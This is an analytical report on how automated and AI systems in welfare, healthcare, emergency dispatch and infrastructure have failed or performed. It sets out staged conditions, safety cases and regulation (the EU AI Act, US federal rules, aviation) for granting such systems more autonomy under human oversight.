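| Who made the finding | Findings of fraud | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

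The widely quoted 93% error rate for Michigan's automated unemployment claims system comes from an earlier, partial audit. The state auditor's 92% is based on appeals, only 8% of which confirmed fraud, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 92% probably overstates how often the software was wrong.

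Even with human involvement, an unacceptable 44% of the findings were wrong. Human involvement may have prevented some errors, but the comparison can't show how many because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random.

The agency stopped purely automated findings in September 2015 and apologised in January 2017. In 2022 the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, and a court gave it final approval in January 2024. Only people who had lost pay or other assets on or after 9 March 2015 could claim from it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. As a result, some people MiDAS had wrongly accused earlier got nothing from it.

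### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch scandal, which Dobbe used as an example of missing safeguards, a risk score helped decide whose claims officials would examine. Bhardwaj adds that the score fed into automated operations that issued repayment orders to families. The sums were ruinous because, as the authorities applied the law, a parent who couldn't prove she had paid a small part of her childcare costs lost her right to the whole benefit. A missing receipt for €200 could lead to a demand for €10,000.

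In its December 2020 report on the scandal, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021 and offered each wronged parent at least €30,000. Later that year the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly because it had used applicants' nationality in its risk scoring.

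### What carries over to modern AI

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch risk score are poor evidence of how often a modern AI system would be wrong. Robodebt used simple division, and MiDAS mostly compared records under fixed rules. Only the Dutch score had learned from past cases, as modern AI does. A current language model might well have avoided Robodebt's central mistake, because it could read a payslip and see that the income had stopped in June.

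These cases are better evidence of how an agency can act on a wrong answer. Any software that decides claims can apply one mistake to everyone, and any agency can send a demand before checking it. People who depend on the benefit can't go elsewhere.

AI could also make mistakes harder to undo. Australia could cancel every debt that relied on averaging because it could identify those debts from its records. If a language model misreads some irregular payslips but not others, an agency has no simple rule for finding the people affected. It may have to re-examine every past decision, and rerunning the same model could give different answers.

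### Predicting what people will do

People with the right documents could disprove the claims Robodebt and MiDAS made about their past, but they can't disprove a prediction about their future this way. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that authorities should generally not base decisions about individuals on machine-learning predictions of what those individuals will do. They studied eight such uses, including software that predicts who will commit another crime, and found that the same problems recurred.

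An agency may not know what to do even when a prediction is correct. Software might correctly predict that a tenant will fall behind on rent, but not whether a loan, a phone call or a new job would prevent it. The data may also measure the wrong thing. Police records, for example, show arrests rather than crimes. People's lives are also hard to predict. In a scientific contest whose results were published in 2020, 160 teams had thousands of facts about each of several thousand families, yet the best predictions were only slightly more accurate than those of a simple model with four variables.

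Wang and colleagues also argue that a proper appeals process would use up much of the saving, because an agency that hears every objection carefully needs many of the caseworkers the software was supposed to replace. They conclude that the agency should have to justify using such a system, rather than critics having to prove that it does harm.

The usual reply is that human officials also make predictions, and make them badly. Two caseworkers can reach different conclusions about the same family, and either may be prejudiced. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gives this reply some support. The study simulated bail decisions in New York City and estimated that an algorithm could jail as many defendants as judges did while reducing missed court dates by up to 25%. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would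 have done if released.

This reply answers people who assume that human decisions are fair, but it doesn't answer the objection that some decisions shouldn't depend on predictions at all. The consequences of a wrong prediction matter a lot here. If an agency wrongly predicts that a claimant will miss a deadline and phones to remind her, she gets one unnecessary call, but if it wrongly predicts fraud and stops her payments, she may lose her home.

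### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals can check many medical predictions within days. They often try to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early treatment saves lives. By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals were using a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, although there was little independent evidence about it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, even though it gave alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model also identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors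 had not treated promptly.

On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Epic's old model scored 0.63 in Michigan, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients, so the result is out of date, but it is still a good reason to test a model locally.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina et al., 2024) reports that care improved after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a different system, COMPOSER. The death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 17%, and more patients received the full recommended treatment on time. The study compared periods before and after the change in one hospital system, so other improvements may have contributed.

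COMPOSER's design makes a real benefit plausible. When a patient's data differ too much from its training data, the program labels the case indeterminate instead of giving a score, which is a practical operating limit. Otherwise it alerts a nurse, and a doctor decides on treatment. A correct alert can start treatment hours earlier, at the risk of false alarms that take up some staff time.

### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

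In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people who are disabled or at least 65, began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Doctors in six states must now either get approval before they provide certain treatments, such as spinal injections for back pain, or have Medicare review the claim before paying. Traditional Medicare had rarely required such approval.

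Six companies use AI to compare requests with Medicare's existing rules. The AI may not make the final decision to refuse payment, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Any refusal must be recommended by a licensed clinician. Cohere Health, which handles Texas, says its software only automates approvals. Emergency care is exempt, as are treatments that would be much riskier if delayed.

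This split is sensible because a wrong approval costs money, while a wrong refusal can leave someone in pain. But the clinician may defer to the software, and while a request waits in a queue, the effect on the patient is the same as a refusal.

The companies also have a financial reason to deny claims. According to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026), Medicare pays them a percentage of the resulting savings, although it says it will penalise wrong decisions and high appeal rates. Penalties based on appeals have no effect when a patient gives up. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old rancher in Oklahoma who spent 10 hours on the road to get one injection. When his clinic asked him to come back to fill in another form, he didn't go.

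The best evidence so far comes from a research letter by Neprash and Barnett, which compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, spinal injections fell by 15.0% and the other services in the trial by 19.5%, relative to earlier levels, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Use of services that did not need approval did not change significantly, so a general decline in care probably does not explain the drop. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the care patients missed was wasteful or necessary.

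The fall also doesn't show that AI judged the requests well. A form that takes an hour to complete would discourage some doctors from offering a treatment, however well or badly the requests were judged. To tell good refusals from bad ones, Medicare would have to track how many of the patients later needed more treatment.

Evidence about delays is less systematic but points to problems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the trial. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, the records show that within three months Medicare had asked at least four of the six companies to explain faults or plan corrections. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the trial, cites *Washington Post* reporting that requests at an Ohio urology group took about two weeks instead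 of the intended 72 hours. In Texas, only 62% of requests succeeded at the first attempt. Some of the other 38% may have lacked documents, so that share isn't an error rate.

Much of the possible saving may not require AI. Skin substitutes, which are used to treat wounds, accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on these services in 2024. Average spending per use had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. Paying less for skin substitutes would save money without delaying any patient's injection.

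The trial's future is also uncertain. A House committee voted in June to stop its funding, according to the National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026), but the companies were still reviewing requests in the autumn.

### Utah's trials of AI prescriptions

Utah is allowing a larger role for AI, in smaller trials. In January 2026 it temporarily waived some rules so that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

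Patients can become seriously ill when their prescriptions aren't renewed in time, so a faster service could prevent harm. The AI checks the patient's prescription history and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. It must pass requests that are complicated or contain conflicting information to a doctor. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes injections.

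The state planned to reduce human review in three phases. According to Healthesystems, a doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy, and reviews every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. After that, doctors check only a random sample.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial. They said they had learned of it only after it went live. They also argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a patient who keeps getting the same drug without an assessment may stay on a poor treatment for years. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That answers the worry about immediate danger, but doesn't explain why the state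 consulted other doctors beforehand and not its own board.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. They thought the AI had been too cautious in about 9 of the other 28 cases.

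It is better for a new system to be too cautious than not cautious enough, since excessive caution takes up doctors' time and delays some patients but doesn't give anyone the wrong drug. The company has said it can adjust the system to approve more, but each adjustment would make the earlier results less relevant.

The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The company also reports that in 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate. This test is easy to pass because the second doctor looked only at cases the first had questioned, so a bad renewal counted as appropriate if either doctor missed the problem. If each doctor independently missed half of all problems, 75% of bad renewals would pass. The state's slides for the board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, offer a fairer comparison, in which doctors agreed with the AI about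 as often as they agreed with each other.

After about three months, the state knew of no serious safety incidents. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, outside testers had found possible weaknesses when people deliberately tried to mislead the system. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The state has since started an independent review and dropped two drugs from the list. In August the trial was still in its first phase.

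In October, Utah let the company Nolla Health go beyond renewing prescriptions. Its AI examines a scan of the patient's face, chooses among eight acne creams and gels, and writes the first prescription itself, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Nolla met with the licensing board before the trial began, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews.

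| | Doctor reviews before the prescription goes out | Doctor reviews every prescription afterwards | Later checks | Highest rate of serious errors still possible if reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | Random sample | About 1 in 420 |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | About 1 in 170 |

The last column applies the rule of three and assumes that each patient gets one prescription and that reviewers miss nothing. One serious error per 170 prescriptions might be tolerable for an acne cream that can only irritate the skin, but not for a heart drug. The phases therefore suit Nolla's trial better, even though its AI has more freedom.

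Spot checks add little protection against rare errors. Suppose an AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a year and makes a serious error in 10 of them. If doctors check a random 10%, they have about a 35% chance of seeing none of the errors. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic's second phase will also rely on a 10% sample, whereas the state's letter to the board describes a clinician reviewing the prescription soon after it is issued. If the company's 10% figure is right, doctors would check about 100 of those 1,000 patients, and the bound in the table would be about 1 in 120.

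### Emergency calls

American emergency call centres use AI mostly for supporting tasks rather than to decide how emergency calls are handled. In a survey of 740 people who work in emergency communications, 42% reported using, testing or considering AI (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). The figure doesn't show how many used it regularly. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

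Milwaukee's 911 centre does not use AI on live calls. Its software creates practice calls for new staff, with background noise such as gunshots, and checks recordings to see whether operators asked the right questions. Trainers used to check a random selection of calls, but the software analyses all of them, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026). A software mistake may lead to unfair feedback for an operator, but it does not delay an ambulance.

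San Diego County's sheriff uses AI to answer calls on the non-emergency line, while dispatchers still answer every emergency call. The non-emergency line gets nearly 400,000 calls a year, about matters such as barking dogs, stolen property and permits. Since March 2026, AI has answered these calls immediately, asked callers what they need and connected them to the right office. When it can't determine what to do, it puts the caller in the queue for a dispatcher.

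In its first week, the AI system kept almost 20% of non-emergency calls from reaching dispatchers. *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that callers who still needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds on one Tuesday, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. The agency's own comparison of two days can't show how much of this 39% reduction came from the AI, because the number of calls or of dispatchers on duty may also have changed.

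One would expect some improvement, because the same dispatchers answer both emergency and non-emergency calls, as Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls* explains. When staff are almost always busy, removing a few calls shortens the queue a lot. In the simplest model of a queue, with one person answering calls that arrive at random, the average wait is proportional to *b*/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of time that person is busy. If she is busy 90% of the time, the ratio is 9. If software takes a tenth of her calls, she is busy 81% of the time and the ratio falls to about 4.3, so the average wait is less than half as long.

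The system's task is also easier than dispatching ambulances. It mostly has to recognise which office a caller needs, and a caller who reaches the wrong one can usually ring again. The danger is that someone with a real emergency rings the non-emergency line and is misrouted, and neither account includes the number of times this happened. If 1 call in 1,000 were an emergency and the AI misrouted 2% of those, it would misroute about eight emergency callers a year. A week of use would include about eight emergencies and probably no misrouted one, so the early results can't rule out that error rate. However, those callers used to wait on hold for minutes before anyone heard them.

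A regional centre in Massachusetts announced in August 2026 that it would gradually introduce a similar service, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

The best evidence on emergency calls comes from an older Danish trial of software that only advised dispatchers. The software listened to calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. Before the trial, it had recognised 84% of cardiac arrests in past recordings, compared with 73% for dispatchers. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial on live calls. When the software suspected a cardiac arrest, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

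Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed cardiac arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about one in eight of the calls the software flagged was a cardiac arrest, which gave dispatchers a good reason to trust their own judgment. The software's higher score on recordings did not show how much it would help a dispatcher already talking to the caller.

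## Conditions for granting more autonomy

Good results on recordings may not carry over to live calls, as the Danish trial showed. Before giving a system more autonomy, an operator therefore needs conditions that outsiders can check in the live service. It should set those conditions before the results come in, so that nobody can choose a threshold they already know the system will pass.

### Eight conditions

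| Condition | What an inspector could check at a dispatch desk | What an inspector could check at a benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Stated operating limits | The languages, phone lines and kinds of call the software covers | The benefits and kinds of income it covers |
| Failure target | The highest acceptable share of life-threatening calls labelled low-risk | The highest acceptable number of wrong refusals per 10,000 claims |
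| Evidence from live use | Hospital records for callers the software assessed | Full re-examination of a random sample, including people who never appealed |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | The share of deliberately strange test calls it hands to a person | The share of unusual payslips it hands to a caseworker |
| Rehearsed fallback | How well dispatchers cope when someone switches the software off | How many claims staff can decide by hand in a week |
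| A way to undo decisions | A prompt call back to everyone labelled low-risk | Records that let staff find and reverse every decision by one version |
| Appeal | A number that reaches a person at once | Payments that continue until a person has decided the appeal |
| Withdrawal triggers | The number of missed emergencies that returns the software to advising | The share of overturned refusals that stops automatic refusals |

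Operating limits are easiest to enforce when the operator controls the surroundings. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, where barriers restrict access to the tracks and a signalling system controls the trains. Such railways have good safety records, but driverless cars face much harder conditions. A dispatch desk's conditions are more like those of a driverless car, because the desk can't control who calls.

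The National Academies suggest specifying a machine-learning component by how much training data it needs and what kinds of variation the data must contain. For dispatch software, that could mean a minimum number of training calls for each language and type of phone line. An inspector can count those calls, but can't tell from the count whether the specification left out a kind of call.

The fallback has to handle all the work the software was doing. Suppose software handles 400 of a dispatch desk's 1,000 daily calls, and the remaining 600 take up 70% of the dispatchers' time. If the software stops, all 1,000 calls would take 117% of their time, so the queue would keep growing. A drill would reveal this shortfall before a real failure does. The desk could then keep reserve staff on call or decide in advance which calls can wait.

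Appeals help more people when they also trigger a wider review, which the tribunal rulings against Robodebt did not do. An agency could commit to re-examining all similar decisions after, say, five appeals succeed for the same reason.

### Claim, argument and evidence

An operator can bring these conditions together in a safety case, in which it states a claim, presents evidence, and argues that the evidence is strong enough to support the claim. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

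An emergency dispatch service might claim that its software can handle low-risk calls alone because it misclassifies fewer than 1 in 10,000 life-threatening calls as low-risk. Its evidence might be 30,000 life-threatening calls without such a mistake. The service would also have to show that future calls will resemble those 30,000, that hospital records correctly identify who was in danger, and that nobody has changed the software since.

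Even accurate evidence can fail to show that a system is safe if the argument built on it has a gap. Suppose the service has correct results for 30,000 callers but couldn't trace another 1,000, some of whom may have died at home. If just 10 of the untraced callers were in mortal danger and the software had labelled them low-risk, its true rate of such errors would be about 1 in 3,000, more than three times the limit. A reviewer who checked only the 30,000 results would not notice.

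A safety case can also become paperwork that fails to identify real dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. He proposed calling such documents "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of collecting proof of safety, and wanted them to be short and easy to understand.

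A dispatch centre that buys a ready-made safety case with its software could repeat the Nimrod mistake, because the supplier knows little about the centre's callers or staff. The centre should itself write at least the parts about local calls and the fallback, and pay an outsider to look for gaps.

### A dispatch system in four stages

Suppose an emergency call centre receives 3,000 life-threatening calls a year and wants software to handle low-risk calls, such as those about sprained ankles, without a dispatcher. The centre will let the software act alone after showing that it mislabels fewer than 1 in 10,000 life-threatening calls as low-risk. By the rule of three, this takes about 30,000 life-threatening calls without such an error, which would take the centre about ten years to receive.

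The centre first runs the software in shadow mode. At every stage, it records the software's label for each call before a dispatcher can influence it, so a wrong label counts as a miss even if the dispatcher corrects it.

| Stage | Who decides | Total life-threatening calls without a miss before the next stage | Miss rate shown | Time at one centre | Time at ten centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
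| Shadow mode | Dispatcher, who can't see the label | 300 | Below 1 in 100 | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| Advice | Dispatcher, who sees the label | 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| Action after approval | Dispatcher, who approves or changes the software's order | 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 10 years | 1 year |
| Acting alone on low-risk calls | Software | No further stage | Continued monitoring | – | – |

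The times are counted from the start of shadow mode, and calls handled before a software change no longer count after it. A single centre would therefore have to use the same version for ten years, and suppliers are unlikely to support one for that long. Ten centres with the same software and similar calls could finish in a year by pooling their data. The centres should also set a minimum period for each stage, because four days of calls can't include both a heatwave and a flu season.

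Pooling results from the ten centres can hide a problem at one of them. If the software misses 1 in 3,000 life-threatening calls at one centre and none at the others, there is a 37% chance that the whole year passes without a miss.

The test will also reject some good software. A program with a true miss rate of 1 in 30,000 calls, three times better than the target, has only a 37% chance of handling 30,000 calls without a miss. A program that misses 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance. The centres could instead extend the test to about 47,400 calls and allow one miss. This would raise the second program's chance of passing to 92%, but make the test more than 50% longer.

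They have to choose between these tests in advance. If they plan for 30,000 calls and extend the test only after a miss, a program exactly at the limit has about an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. Every further extension would make it easier for an unsafe program to pass.

When the software acts alone, the centres need a rule for withdrawing it. At the target rate, ten centres together would expect three misses a year. If they withdraw the software after seven misses within a year, they will do so needlessly in about 3% of years. If the miss rate triples, this rule will detect the change within a year about 79% of the time. A single centre would expect only 0.3 misses a year. Withdrawing the software after two misses would give that centre a similar rate of false alarms but only a 23% chance of detecting a tripling within a year, so the centre should also watch for earlier signs, such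 as callers who ring back because they are getting worse.

A more cautious dispatch centre could first let the software send ambulances without approval and only later let it decide that a call can wait, although this would save its dispatchers less time.

### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets similar conditions for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy or maximum failure rate. The supplier must state the accuracy in the instructions and protect the system against manipulation, and may use backup or fail-safe plans.

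The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out a duty of human oversight that must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output, and stop it in a safe state. These are most of the powers a reviewer needs, but the article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

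*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness and security provisions. Technical standards could make words like "appropriate" more precise, and a supplier that follows an officially published standard is legally presumed to comply. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

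The missing standards are one reason the duties for high-risk AI don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency dispatch, welfare and critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

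The postponement also matters after 2027 because a supplier that sells one unit of a dispatch program before the deadline can keep selling the same model to other centres without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This spares centres from replacing working software, but gives the supplier a reason not to make a major safety improvement. Systems intended for public authorities do have a final deadline, which the original Act set at August 2030.

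*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Those who think the duties are too weak could also object to the delay, because it leaves the vague wording of Articles 14 and 15 in place. More time will help only if the standards bodies use it to define tests that suppliers can pass or fail.

### Which systems count as high-risk

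In the examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, dispatch software is high-risk even if it only helps a call-taker judge how serious a call is, as the Danish software did, but plain transcription is not. Software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is also high-risk even if a caseworker then takes over, which is sensible given the Dutch scandal.

The line is harder to follow for power grids. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which accompanies draft guidelines, includes software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but excludes software that detects them for a human operator to check. Many control-room tools do both. The page also excludes software that only warns operators of a coming outage, on the grounds that a false warning creates no outage, but in the 2003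 blackout the danger came from alarms that failed to sound.

The supplier has some influence over the classification because it determines a part's purpose. Under the Omnibus, a part counts as a safety component if that purpose is to prevent or reduce danger. Tools meant solely for efficiency or convenience don't meet this test. A part can still qualify if its failure would endanger people or property, so a regulator that knows enough about the system can challenge the supplier's label.

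### American federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train operators, and provide human oversight and a fail-safe. They must also offer people a way to appeal, which Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act do not require. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

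An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work. The officer must justify the waiver in writing and report it to the budget office within 30 days. A waiver can be reasonable, for example if switching off an old fraud filter during a test would expose thousands of accounts. But the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt, so an agency could avoid the rules by calling a large deployment a pilot.

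Outsiders can't easily tell whether agencies comply. The memorandum requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses and summaries of waivers, but not the test results. Six months after the deadline, lawmakers still had to ask whether the Transportation Department had classified SMART as high-impact.

### Aircraft, cars and nuclear plants

Aviation regulators are starting with AI that helps people. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI into assistance (level 1), teamwork between people and AI (level 2) and advanced automation (level 3). Its 2024 concept paper gives guidance for only the first two levels, and in November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal rules. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also recommends starting with low-risk uses. It distinguishes programs that stop learning before they enter service from those that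 keep learning in use, because evidence about the first kind stays valid for longer. The EU's AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly, because the Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when writing aviation rules.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can demand a recall if it finds a safety defect. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the government plans to implement the full system in the second half of 2027. The industry specification PAS 8800, published in December 2024, calls for an assurance argument, similar to a small safety case, for a car's AI components.

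The nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published joint principles for AI in September 2024. The regulators consider how much the AI does by itself and how serious its failure would be, and advise designers to manage the consequences of AI failures through the design of the whole plant. This advice continues the older British practice of limiting how much safety may depend on software.

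None of these documents sets a separate failure rate for machine learning. They mostly describe how a developer should build a system and argue that it is safe, so a regulator has to be able to judge that argument.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator relies too much on the manufacturer's account. Boeing had added control software called MCAS, which used fixed rules rather than machine learning. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

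The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing increased the maximum distance MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. Flight-test staff at the FAA knew about it, but key certification engineers there said they did not.

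Boeing also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS command. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's tests had left out the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off, which made the tests easier than the real emergency. Dispatch software could similarly pass a misleading review if the supplier assumed that dispatchers would notice wrong labels and tested this only on quiet afternoons.

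After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure but kept the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months later. A rule agreed in advance for when to withdraw the aircraft might have grounded the fleet sooner. Boeing later changed MCAS, the flight-control software, to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they indicated a problem.

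It is hard for regulators to avoid delegating work to manufacturers, which have more engineers and know their products better. American airlines had a very good safety record for years while the FAA delegated in this way. But a regulator can require the manufacturer to report whenever it gives the software more power, and can test the most dangerous assumptions itself. For AI, those tests should include how operators respond to a plausible mistake.

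### Bounded autonomy for infrastructure

A system can have a lot of freedom in some tasks and none in others. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) call this bounded autonomy and recommend it for AI in critical infrastructure, especially robots. They argue that AI can handle the kinds of variation found in its training data but may behave unpredictably in an unprecedented crisis. Because many other services depend on power and communications, a resulting failure can spread far beyond where it began.

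They match four forms of oversight to different tasks:

- **No routine human involvement**, within fixed safety limits, for actions such as balancing a grid within milliseconds.
- **Supervision**, in which a person can interrupt or take over, for steady operation and predictive maintenance.
- **Approval before each action**, for decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore a failed service.
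- **Human command**, in which people set the goals and limits, for crises and disaster recovery.

One grid could use all four at the same time. The arrangement works only if people can monitor the AI, interrupt it and take control in time, so the grid operator should test how long a handover takes. If staff need 40 seconds to understand a fault that spreads in 10, their supervision offers little protection, and automatic equipment has to contain the fault.

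Sharma and Pursiainen base their categories on earlier research, standards and law, and have not tested them in working infrastructure. For transport, they recommend human approval or command in emergencies. This is hard to apply to cars, because a driverless car about to hit someone can't wait for either.

Another drawback of giving people control in a crisis is that stress and too much information impair their judgement, as Sharma and Pursiainen note. Like Bainbridge, they recommend simulator training.

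### Autonomy readiness levels

Some researchers want a standard scale for showing how ready an AI system is to work by itself. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation convene a group to decide whether "autonomy readiness levels" are worth developing for civilian safety-critical uses. The levels would be based on the technology readiness scale that Cummings applied to driverless cars, and would measure how well a system carries out a person's instructions as circumstances change. Carchidi suggests inviting experts from two related projects at DARPA, the American military research agency, to join the group.

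Browne and Bailey (2025) make a similar proposal for weapons and other combat systems. They argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that current readiness assessments miss factors specific to AI, and they propose a separate framework for judging how mature and trustworthy the AI is.

A common scale of readiness would help a small town that can't afford its own AI specialists to compare products. But a single overall rating could mislead the town, because a dispatch program might be ready for clear calls in English but not for calls in Polish over a bad line. A useful rating would specify the task, the operating limits, the level of delegation and the software version. Such a rating would be close to a summary of the safety case, and a buyer would still have to check whether local calls were similar to those it covered.

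Some object that expecting "five nines" (99.999% accuracy) from complex machine learning is unrealistic. Carchidi replies that a component with more errors than engineers traditionally accept would threaten the whole system, and that isolating it until its errors don't matter would remove most of its value. This goes too far, because the fixed-rule monitor in the earlier dispatch example reduced dangerous errors a hundredfold while the AI program still did most of the work. Carchidi is right that such protection removes some of the AI's value, since every false alarm from the monitor sends a call to a person or a simpler backup.

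### Are fixed thresholds arbitrary?

A threshold of 1 in 10,000 is partly arbitrary, because software that misses 1 call in 9,900 is hardly more dangerous than software that misses 1 in 10,100. The usual 95% confidence level is also a convention. The dispatch centre would need about 23,000 calls without a miss at 90% confidence and about 46,000 at 99%, so the choice of confidence level could change the wait from less than 8 years to more than 15.

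However, a centre without a fixed threshold still has to decide when to let the software act alone. If it decides after seeing the results, a manager who has already paid for the software can find a reason to accept them. Granting autonomy in stages also makes each threshold matter less, because software that narrowly misses the threshold for acting alone can keep working with human approval. The centre should publish its reasons for choosing the threshold and review that choice on a fixed schedule, so that it can correct a bad one without adjusting the standard to suit one product.

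### Are machines held to a standard that no human meets?

Without the alerts, dispatchers in the Danish trial failed to recognise almost one in ten cardiac arrests. Most of those patients presumably still got an urgent ambulance, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 1 in 10,000 target. But human dispatchers may well fail to meet that target too.

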